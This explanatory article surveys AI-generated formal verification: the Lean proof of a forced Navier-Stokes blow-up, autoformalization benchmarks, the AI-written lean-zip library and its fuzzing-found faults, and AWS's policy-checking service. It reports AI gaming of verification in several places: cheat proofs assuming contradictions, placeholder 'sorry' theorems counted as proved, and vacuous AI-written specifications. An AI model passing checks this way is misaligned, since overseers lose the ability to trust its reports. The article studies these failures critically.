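Blow-up would be easy to construct if the force were unrestricted. One could choose any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite at time 1, insert it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force. The equation would then hold, but the force would normally become infinite too, which Fefferman's conditions exclude. The difficulty is to find a flow in which acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity all become huge but cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth.

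The mathematicians Lei and Ren have rewritten the construction for human readers in two papers. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they build a flow that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks and speeds up, but this flow leaves a remainder that is not smooth. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), they add small, rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect on the momentum cancels that remainder. Repeated corrections leave only a smooth force.

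In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American, 21 September), Howlett reports the objection that most experts think of the problem without an external force and want to know whether a fluid can blow up by its own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that the Clay problem is settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". On 17 September, three mathematicians had posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot extend to the unforced problem, because the blow-up disappears when the force is removed.

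The loophole is indeed the external force, and on the other side there is a good deal to say for using it. Diego Córdoba, who developed the approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, points out that "all fluids we know of are under some kind of external force". Fefferman also did not let the force in by accident. C and D mention it explicitly, and he sets out in detail how smooth it must be and how quickly it must fade. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules*, a solution must solve the problem as the official description defines it, which C does. (OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.)

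Howlett overstates the language model's role by saying that it in a sense found and exploited the loophole. OpenAI's staff gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been working on blow-up with a force for several years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, had just applied Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach to the Euler equations.

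Fefferman wrote that the four alternatives give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Critics say that alternative C turned out not to retain the heart of the problem. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts had left the force out because they assumed it made no difference to blow-up. The proof posted on 17 September is strong evidence against that assumption. The critics seem right about which question matters more, but they are objecting to the official description. OpenAI's proof answers the question as written, and no proof checker could have detected the problem they describe.

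### Writing C in Lean

A formal version of C has to reproduce all of Fefferman's conditions. C is a nonexistence claim, so it becomes easier to prove when the definition of a solution is too strict. If a mistake in the Lean definition prevented any flow from counting as a solution, C would follow immediately for every force, and Lean would accept the trivial proof. A simple test is to prove in Lean that a fluid at rest with no force on it satisfies the definition, though this would catch only the crudest mistakes.

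Such slips are easy to make because some Lean definitions differ from ordinary usage. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so "*a* − *b* is never negative" is a theorem that compiles and has a one-line proof, even though it is false for ordinary subtraction.

The official text also leaves choices to the translator. Fefferman begins each statement with "Take *ν* > 0", which could mean every viscosity or just one. This choice doesn't matter, because rescaling turns a breakdown at one viscosity into a breakdown at any other. If *u*(*x*, *t*) blows up with viscosity 1, then *νu*(*x*, *νt*) blows up with viscosity *ν*, under a suitably rescaled force. The treatment of the pressure in B and D could matter more. The original text requires the velocity to be periodic in space, and an erratum adds that the pressure must be periodic as well. A translator who worked from the uncorrected text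 would formalise a different problem, because the added condition reduces the number of flows that count as solutions, which makes B harder to prove and D easier.

A reader commenting on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a Computational Complexity blog post from the day after the announcement, thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean itself, but presumed that somebody had checked the statement by then. Yet *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* records no announcement, up to 20 September, that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code in a clean environment, audited its axioms and confirmed that its statements are C and D. Volunteers checked the Riemann proof much more quickly, perhaps partly because its statement was already in Mathlib.

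### Where the Lean proof leaves the manuscript

On the day of the announcement, Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. But OpenAI had published two proofs, and Lean had checked only one of them.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with a small example why the difference matters. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They asked GPT‑6 Astra to write a faulty argument for it in Lean. The argument factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression is 1. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted the result would conclude that the faulty argument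 was sound.

The cause is how such translations usually proceed. The AI drafts a Lean proof using the prose as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks the draft only against the formal theorem, not against the prose. If the prose contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from the prose.

Bastounis and colleagues document two discrepancies in OpenAI's proof. They used GPT‑6 Astra, the model OpenAI had credited with the formalization, to find them, which took about three minutes each time. They then worked through the manuscript and the code by hand.

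Given a smooth function *F* on the plane that has average zero and repeats in both directions, Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript gives the function *φ* whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is *F*. To bound *φ* and its derivatives up to order *m*, the manuscript requires bounds on the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4, while the closest Lean theorem requires them up to order *m* + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. *F* can be written as a sum of waves with frequencies *k*. Control of *m* + 4 derivatives makes the size of each wave fall off like 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). Reversing the derivative can multiply this by |*k*|, and differentiating *φ* *m* times multiplies it by another |*k*|^*m*, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions, 3 is the smallest whole-number power for which the sum converges. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that needs 1/|*k*|⁴, and therefore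 one more derivative of *F*. It appears that the manuscript's calculation is right and the Lean proof assumes one more derivative than necessary. But the Lean check is no evidence for the bound that the manuscript states.

The other mismatch is in the uniqueness argument that C requires. It takes the difference between two supposed solutions and shows that it is zero. To do this, it has to limit how much the pressure can contribute near the edge of a ball of radius *R*. Let *B* measure the size of the velocity difference in that region, and *A* the size of its gradient. The constant *C* does not depend on *R*, and its value may differ between the two bounds:

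- manuscript: (*C*/*R*) · [(*B* + 1)·*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4)·*B*^(3/4)]
- Lean: *C* · [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)·(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4)·*B*^(3/4)]

With *A* and *B* fixed, both bounds shrink to zero as *R* grows, but neither obviously follows from the other. The manuscript's proof cites a theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses only a much easier case of that theorem, together with another inequality that involves the gradient *A*. A likely reason is that a Lean proof cannot cite a paper. Every theorem it uses must already exist in Lean or be proved there, so it may be quicker to use easier facts. The Lean result is also stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time before the end of the interval, while the manuscript's holds at almost every time.

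### How much the mismatch matters

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. They conclude that the prose proof needs the same peer review as any other.

In OpenAI's defence, people who formalise mathematics routinely change intermediate bounds, and nobody objects if the main theorem survives. OpenAI's repository offers formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, a phrase that can reasonably mean its main theorems. The Lean proof is probably also some evidence that the manuscript's overall strategy is sound. GPT‑6 Astra went from prose to finished code in 17 hours, which would be surprising if it had first had to fill a fundamental gap in the manuscript.

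This defence works for the theorem but not for the individual lemmas. A mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives has to check the manuscript, because the corresponding Lean theorem supports only five. Most mathematicians will also learn the method from the prose, not the code, so an error in the prose would do harm even if the theorem is true.

The best evidence for the prose must therefore come from readers. NPR reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct but found it very hard to learn anything from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans". Lei and Ren claim no original contribution, but they add evidence that Lean could not, because they had to understand the construction well enough to explain it. But they also introduce a new model for part of it, so their account may be sound at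 points where the original is obscure or mistaken.

Mathematicians may increasingly write their prose proofs after the Lean code. Computational Complexity observes that they now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written it up properly. Buckmaster and Alpöge already had a Lean proof of their Euler result when they began rewriting the barely readable English version that the language models had produced. In such cases there may be no trustworthy manuscript to compare with the code.

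### Translating whole theories

Checking one theorem statement by hand is manageable, but a textbook contains hundreds of interdependent definitions and theorems. A mistake in an early definition affects everything that uses it.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI can translate such texts faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a polynomial equation depending on *n* has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *r* does not exist, and they hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark. No algorithm can determine in general whether *r* exists, even given a device that could tell which programs eventually stop.

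Lean would not detect the problem. The equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0 always has the solution *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then sets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and the remark compiles.

The example is a good warning about default values, but the general conclusion is less convincing. A translator could write "if such an *n* exists, then …", which keeps the textbook author's assumption without requiring anyone to decide whether it holds. The theorem also covers every possible text, including ones that nobody would write. AI systems now find many proofs, even though similar limits apply to that task.

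Experience with real books is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a library of 45,000 Lean declarations, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users quickly found serious faults. Meta claimed success for 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that, in algebraic geometry, the system had apparently proved exactly the results already in Mathlib.

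*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models detect such faults. Its benchmark, FaithAlign, contains 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements, along with the definitions and conventions they depend on. In one case, a convention given early in a linear algebra textbook allows vector spaces to be real or complex, but the Lean version of a later exercise allows only complex ones. That Lean version, which came from the human-made collection ProofNet, looks correct when compared with the exercise alone.

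On this test, a model must match each phrase of the informal text with a piece of Lean code and label the match as faithful or unfaithful. It must also report conditions that appear in only the text or only the code. Of the 460 pairs, 296 contain at least one defect.

GPT‑6 Astra had the best score for finding defects, 47.8% on a measure that penalises both missed defects and false alarms. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective pairs, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more. These figures imply that it found the defect in about 70% of the pairs with only one. The scoring is strict, since a model that notices a problem but marks too broad a passage earns only partial credit. Even so, a statement is not safe to build on if the reviewer has found one mistake and missed another.

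Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from some pairs, so that in 85 cases nobody could tell whether the translation was faithful. The best model identified 24 of these cases as impossible to judge, and models often gave a definite verdict on the rest. Meta's approach of letting AI systems check one another's translations is vulnerable to this overconfidence.

People are more reliable but slow. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating the benchmark, and the labelled matches still changed noticeably when a second expert reviewed them. At that pace, annotating Meta's 45,000 declarations would take about 65 person-years. A simple check for faithfulness would be faster, but it would still take far longer than the AI takes to produce the next library.

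## A compression program written and proved correct by AI

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can prove a theorem about a Lean function and then run that function. In February 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean. The original is a C library for compressing data, used in a great many programs. On 28 February, de Moura announced in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Claude had also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original file. Claude had little human guidance and no special training in proofs.

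The result is called lean-zip. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026), Claude worked on it in about 660 sessions between 19 February and 22 April. The main theorem took at most nine days. Senjak (2018) had already programmed a compression algorithm in Coq and proved that decompression reverses it, but lean-zip was new in that a general-purpose language model produced both the program and the proof.

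### What the theorem covers

Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, including DEFLATE, the compression algorithm at its core. This version passed the original library's tests. Claude then proved several theorems about it, and in February it was still working on a faster version that it would prove equivalent to the first. With shortened names and the size limit written as a power of two, the main theorem reads like this in Lean:

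```
theorem round_trip (input : ByteArray) (lvl : UInt8)
    (small : input.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress input lvl) = .ok input
```

If you compress any sequence of fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte) at any compression level and then decompress the result, the decompressor finishes without an error and returns exactly the original bytes.

The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. A common way to guarantee that a function always stops is to give it a budget of steps, called fuel, and make it report an error when the fuel runs out. Claude then had to prove that the fuel is sufficient, and it chose a limit for which it could. De Moura calls the limit a "proof engineering artifact" that a human engineer would probably have removed. In the raw DEFLATE theorem that CC reproduces, the limit is a parameter, so the caller chooses a maximum output size and the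 round trip works for all data below it.

The theorem covers an enormous number of files but only one property. A compressor that returned its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same, would satisfy it. The theorem does not guarantee that compressed files are smaller or that other programs can read them. Evidence for either has to come from the tests and from lean-zip's other theorems. This theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send a file that it did not compress.

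### Two faults outside the proof

In April, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the false Collatz disproof to a small proof of False, tested lean-zip with another Claude agent. Gopinathan first removed all theorems and documentation from the code, so that evidence of the verification would not lead the agent to give up early (Gopinathan 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

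The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It also used tools that detect invalid memory access, and it wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours, executed the code 105,823,818 times and exposed two faults.

The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to read that many bytes without comparing the number with the actual size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and crash. This is a denial of service, since an attacker can stop the program but not take it over. The standard unzip program checks the size first. This part of lean-zip had no specification and no theorems.

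The second, more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory and files for every compiled Lean program. To read *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, using 64-bit numbers that start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was therefore 23. The runtime then read the file into this small space and could overwrite the memory beyond it. Attackers can often use such an error to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this error, as could a five-line Lean program unrelated to compression. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists a fix on 14 April, which makes the runtime report that it is out of memory instead.

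The same unchecked number in the header led to both faults. If someone had proved that lean-zip never requests more bytes than the file contains, the crafted ZIP files would have done no harm. But no proof about lean-zip could have revealed the runtime error itself, because in the proof a byte array is a mathematical sequence, with no memory to overwrite.

The trusted base of a running program is therefore larger than that of a theorem. Besides Lean's kernel and axioms, it includes the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, removed the compiler from this list by extending their proof to the compiled code. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post inspired by lean-zip, describes an attempt to prove that hand-optimised machine code matches Lean functions. The approach worked for tiny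 functions, but neither the blogger nor several language models could extend it to larger ones.

### Whether "proved correct" was a fair description

One view is that the proof held. Neither fault was in code that the theorems cover, and fixing both faults does not affect any theorem. Gopinathan accepts this and compares the case with CompCert, a verified C compiler. Researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Some readers complained that Gopinathan's title wrongly suggested a flaw in the proof.

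The other view is that users run the whole program, so a crash matters to them wherever it starts. In slides for a talk on 8 May, weeks after the tests, de Moura still said the AI had "proved the code correct". A user who read that would not expect a 156-byte file to stop their server from working.

Both sides agree on the facts, but the phrase "proved correct" doesn't specify which property was proved or which code the proof covers. "Proved to recover the original data" would have been accurate and nearly as impressive. De Moura acknowledges in his slides that a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is what they meant.

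The 105 million runs are also weaker evidence for the theorem than they may appear. They mainly show that the code is free of memory errors, which is probably due more to Lean as a language than to the round-trip proof. The archive code, which had no theorems, also had no memory errors of its own.

### What a specification can leave out

A sorting routine shows how easily a specification can be too weak. Suppose that it requires only that the numbers in the output be in order. A routine that returns the empty list for every input satisfies this. Adding conditions helps only gradually:

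| Requirement | A wrong output it allows for the input 2, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| In order | the empty list |
| In order, same length | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, same set of values | 1, 1, 2 |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | none |

The last version determines the output completely, but it still allows a very slow routine. Running time can also matter for security. One of de Moura's examples is an encryption library whose running time reveals information about the secret key, and a specification that covers only outputs would not rule this out.

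Even a complete specification does not prevent the other kind of failure, in which the machine behaves differently from the mathematical model used in the proof. Many sorting routines find the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. This always works with ordinary whole numbers, but in a program that uses signed 32-bit numbers, which go up to 2,147,483,647, adding 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion gives a negative result. The program would fail even though the proof about whole numbers was still valid.

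ImperialViolet gives an example of a much stronger specification, for part of a decoder for the compression format Zstandard. The decoder moves between the states of a table, and each state stands for a symbol. In an example with 16 states, five stand for the same symbol. The decoder reads one more bit in two of these states and two more bits in the other three, so the five lead to 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 16 next states. These include every state in the table exactly once. The theorem guarantees that the same holds for the states of every symbol in every table the program builds. Language models proved it in about 20 minutes. The seL4 developers, who worked without such help, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

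But this theorem applies only if the program succeeds in building a table, so a program that always failed to build one would satisfy it. The theorem also does not specify which states belong to which symbol, so a decoder could satisfy it and still misread files from other Zstandard programs. The blogger's ordinary tests, which use three sample tables from the official description of the format, help with both problems.

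As a shortcut for cases like sorting, de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, using it as the specification, and proving that the fast program always gives the same output.

### Translating existing Rust code into Lean

In lean-zip, the code in the theorem is also the source code of the running program. Most companies would rather keep the programs they have. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) of the company Runtime Verification start from cryptographic code in Rust, a language for fast, memory-safe programs. Tools called Aeneas and Hax translate Rust functions into Lean, people and AI provers write proofs about the translation, and Lean's kernel checks them. The Lean code is a formal proxy, and the computer still runs the Rust code.

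Some of the code comes from Plonky3, a toolkit for building cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. One step "folds" a polynomial *f* into a polynomial about half as long. Every polynomial splits into even and odd powers, *f*(*x*) = *e*(*x*²) + *x*·*o*(*x*²), and folding with a number *β* gives *e* + *β*·*o*. The code computes the value of the folded polynomial at *x*² from two values of *f*:

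(*f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*) + *β*·(*f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*))/*x*) / 2

This works because the sum of the two values is 2*e*(*x*²) and their difference is 2*x*·*o*(*x*²). For *f*(*x*) = 3 + 5*x*, *x* = 2 and *β* = 4, the values are 13 and −7, and the formula gives (6 + 40)/2 = 23, which equals 3 + 4 × 5.

Plonky3 does this arithmetic with remainders modulo a prime *p*. Klaus and colleagues proved that the Lean translation matches the definition of folding in a formal cryptography library. They also proved that none of the translation's 13 arithmetic operations overflows if *p*² is below 2⁶⁴ and the inputs are below *p*. The translation keeps the machine's limits on the size of numbers, so the proof covers errors like the one in the sorting example.

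However, the theorem covers only a rewritten version of Plonky3's function. The original works with many number systems, and Aeneas could not translate it, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote it for 64-bit integers alone. They state that the two versions are equivalent. Such rewriting is not always necessary. According to de Moura's slides, Microsoft's engineers use Aeneas to verify a cryptographic library as written.

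AI provers contributed only modestly. One, Aleph, proved two theorems about a function that decides how much to fold in each round. Both set upper limits on the function's result, so a function that always returned 0 would satisfy them. Four other theorems about the function still contained the placeholder "sorry", although a summary table in the paper lists six theorems as proved. People still had to choose the specifications and find the loop invariants, facts that stay true each time a loop repeats.

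The translators and the Rust compiler are part of the trusted base. An independent analysis found that Hax's translations of some Rust code behave differently from the original, and Klaus and colleagues kept to simple functions for which they consider Hax reliable. Their method does not cover calls to outside libraries or "unsafe" Rust, which bypasses some of the compiler's memory checks. The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, use testing to check that their Rust program matches their Lean model. Every night they run both on about 100 million random inputs and compare the results.

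### Benchmarks of verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could turn formal specifications into programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, use an SMT solver to do much of the proving. In Lean the model has to construct more of the proof itself, but the trusted base is smaller.

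The tasks differed between languages, and many were easy. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages, with matching specifications written by experts. A second language model judged whether each accepted program used the algorithm the task required.

| Model and result | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, accepted by the verifier | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
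| GPT-5.3 Codex, accepted and right algorithm | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini-3 Flash, accepted by the verifier | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3 Flash, accepted and right algorithm | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Some of the rejected programs relied on cheats, such as assuming a contradiction. Others used a simpler algorithm that also met the specification. Both models are older than the one that formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, so current success rates are probably higher.

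Zhao and colleagues also examined the specifications of representative hard tasks by removing one condition at a time and showing what went wrong. For example, without the condition that a sorted list must contain the original elements, any sorted list would satisfy the specification. They cite a report that 10% of the specifications in another benchmark, Verina, contained errors, even though its creators had checked them with tests.

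Weak specifications are a bigger problem when the AI writes the specifications as well as the program. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published system that writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs written for a standard set of coding problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what the output must satisfy. Dafny checked such things as whether these programs always stop, but not whether their answers were right. The model was following its instructions, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition either. Most of the programs were correct, with 92.6% of all 1,640 passing the basic tests, but Dafny's acceptance was little evidence of that.

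Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. It produced 1,545 fully verified Rust programs for a set of programming-contest problems, and 229 of them (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests may explain some of these failures, but weak specifications are another obvious possible cause. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, a specification might require only that the answer not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass verification.

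They therefore tested the specifications directly by running each postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs to see whether it distinguished them. They did this for 1,316 programs that Dafny had verified and that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 passed the specification test and the accompanying checks. Most of the other 781 programs were probably correct and had valid proofs, but those proofs did not establish that the programs solved the problem.

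## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: chatbot answers tested against written policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that translates a company's written policies into logic and tests chatbot answers against them. A refund policy is many pages of English, whereas the specification of a compression library fits into a few lines of Lean. A customer-service chatbot that misstates the policy can lose the company money and trust. When the service became generally available in August 2025, AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues explain how the service, which they call ARc, works and report a soundness of over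 99%.

Two research systems from 2023 had already combined language models with logic software. Logic-LM translated a problem into symbolic form, ran a solver and used the solver's error messages to correct the translation. In LINC, a language model translated premises and conclusions into first-order logic, and a theorem prover did the inference. Both translated the background facts again for every question, whereas ARc translates the policy once, so people can correct the translation and reuse it.

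### From a policy document to rules

ARc first splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements it can formalise, declares variables for them and writes rules in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. If a rule has a syntax error, the language model receives the error message and tries again. ARc then combines the rules from all passages into one policy model. Different passages may use different names for the same thing, so ARc merges variables that appear close in meaning. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

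A variable can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one value from a fixed list, such as parental, medical, bereavement or personal leave. Each variable also has an English description. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy, because language models later use them to match a customer's words to variables.

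People can then optionally correct the policy model. They can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in English sentences built from templates, review warnings about contradictory rules and unused variables, and write test questions with the verdicts they expect. The solver can also generate test cases whose correct verdict under the rules is known. If an expert disagrees with one of those verdicts, the mistake must be in the rules.

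### A 30-day refund rule and its verdicts

Take an invented policy: "Customers can return an item for a refund within 30 days of purchase if they have the receipt. Otherwise we give no refund." A policy model for it could look like this:

```
(assert (>= days 0))
(assert (=> (and (<= days 30) hasReceipt) refund))
(assert (=> (> days 30) (not refund)))
(assert (=> (not hasReceipt) (not refund)))
```

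SMT-LIB puts each operator before the things it applies to, and `=>` means "if … then". The variable `days` is the number of days since the purchase.

When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and answer together into a premise *P* (the facts of the case) and a conclusion *C* (the chatbot's claim). A long answer can yield several pairs. ARc then gives each pair one of seven verdicts. In the first four rows below, the chatbot's answer is "You can have a refund", so *C* is `refund`.

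| What the customer says | Premise *P* | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I bought it 12 days ago and have the receipt." | `days` = 12 and `hasReceipt` | Valid | the rules and *P* imply *C* |
| "I bought it 45 days ago and have the receipt." | `days` = 45 and `hasReceipt` | Invalid | the rules and *P* imply that *C* is false |
| "I bought it 12 days ago." | `days` = 12 | Satisfiable | *C* may be true or false |
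| "I'm going to buy it in a week." | `days` = −7 | Impossible | the rules contradict *P* |
| "I bought it about a month ago." | `days` = 30 or `days` = 31 | TranslationAmbiguous | the translations disagree |
| "Do you sell gift cards?" | none | NoTranslations | no variable fits |
| a message with hundreds of claims | none | TooComplex | the text or its translation is too long |

To test for Valid, the solver looks for a case in which the rules and *P* hold but *C* is false. The first row has no such case, because the second rule forces `refund` to be true. For the third row, the solver finds one case with a receipt and a refund and another with neither. ARc returns both, and the chatbot can use them to ask about the receipt or mention it in its answer. ARc tests for Impossible before Valid and Invalid, because a contradiction implies everything, so any answer to a contradictory question would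 otherwise count as both.

A verdict of Impossible often means that the policy model is wrong. An and colleagues describe a case from the airline Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions in a later section. ARc turned this into two rules, one refusing a refund whenever the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, and one granting a refund to anyone denied boarding. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that she was eligible for a refund, ARc returned Impossible and displayed the two conflicting rules.

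This error is easy to fix once someone sees it, but until then it can also lead to wrong approvals. Together, the two rules imply that nobody who missed an operating flight was denied boarding. If a chatbot told a passenger, "Your flight left without you, so you can't have been denied boarding", the correct verdict under these rules would be Valid.

A Valid verdict also covers only what the policy's variables capture. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, ARc may confirm the claim.

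### What the logic can express

ARc uses a fragment of logic called QF_NIRA (quantifier-free non-linear integer and real arithmetic). Its formulas can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare numbers, and join statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". They cannot contain "for all" or "there exists". ARc's version also has no functions or relations, so each variable holds a single fact about a single case.

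A refund policy therefore cannot directly require every item in an order to be unopened if the number of items varies. The workaround is a true-or-false variable such as `allItemsUnopened`. A language model then has to infer its value from the customer's message, and the solver cannot check whether that inference is correct.

An and colleagues chose the fragment because policies written for people rarely contain complex quantification. This seems right for most rules, but everyday questions, including the main example in their paper, often contain an implicit "there exists". In that example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are sold in packs of five, cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar each. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. There is also a 10%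 tax on what the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says it is not enough.

The chatbot is right if the visitor doesn't buy credits. The fee is $37.50 less 40%, plus $10, which makes $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. If she buys credits, the fee rises to $38.125, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost her $9. She then spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, and can get in with six cents left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's wrong answer when asked to judge it. ARc did not approve it and returned a verdict of Satisfiable, with one scenario in which the visitor buys credits and one in which she doesn't.

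But the correct answer, "Yes", would get the same verdict. The visitor is asking whether any way of paying works, while the variable `isEntryAllowed` concerns one particular way of paying, which her question doesn't specify. To have a good chance of a Valid verdict, the chatbot would have to say "Yes, if you buy 15 credits", which is more helpful, although the plain "Yes" is also correct.

Allowing rules to multiply variables makes QF_NIRA undecidable, by Matiyasevich's theorem. AWS warns that policies with non-linear arithmetic may cause a timeout or a TooComplex verdict. Many policy rules, such as one that calculates 75% of a fee, need only linear arithmetic.

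### When translators agree

A single mistranslation can make the verdict wrong, so ARc has three language models independently translate each question and answer. The solver then compares the translations by meaning, so it treats "`days` is at most 30" and "`days` is not more than 30" as the same. A translation supports the pair *P*, *C* if it implies "if *P* then *C*" without contradicting *P*, since a translation that contradicted *P* would imply "if *P* then *C*" trivially. By default, the verdict is TranslationAmbiguous unless all three translations support a pair, but AWS lets customers change this threshold.

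Agreement between translators is weaker evidence of a correct reading if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two translators each misread 5% of statements. If their errors are independent, both misread the same statement 0.25% of the time, so they agree on a wrong reading at most that often. If the second translator instead repeats 40% of the first one's mistakes, they agree on a wrong reading 2% of the time, which is at least eight times as often.

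Language models are likely to make the same mistakes because they learn from similar text and a badly written sentence is hard for all of them to interpret. In ARc they also share the policy model. If the rules in the refund example used "fewer than 30 days" where the policy means "at most 30", a chatbot could wrongly refuse a refund on day 30. Three perfect translations of its answer would agree, and ARc would return a verdict of Valid.

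*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a related method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translates each rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. Z3 checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they are not, another step looks for the faulty translation and repairs it.

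Before repairs, the two versions agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs, about 16% of the rules with equivalent versions still failed an automatic comparison between the original English and the intermediate English text. That comparison is unreliable, so one of the researchers also judged 25 formalizations without knowing whether they had passed the equivalence check. The researcher found a detail wrong in 1 of the 14 that had passed and in 3 of the 11 that had failed. Agreement therefore seems to be evidence of a faithful translation, but the sample is too small to show how strong that evidence is.

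If the first translation in the roundtrip drops a condition, the English made from it will lack that condition too, and the last translation cannot restore it. Amazon's three translators all read the original text, which should make shared omissions less common. The patterns that Amrollahi and colleagues could not repair included limits that depend on another quantity, as well as exceptions, and refund policies contain many of both.

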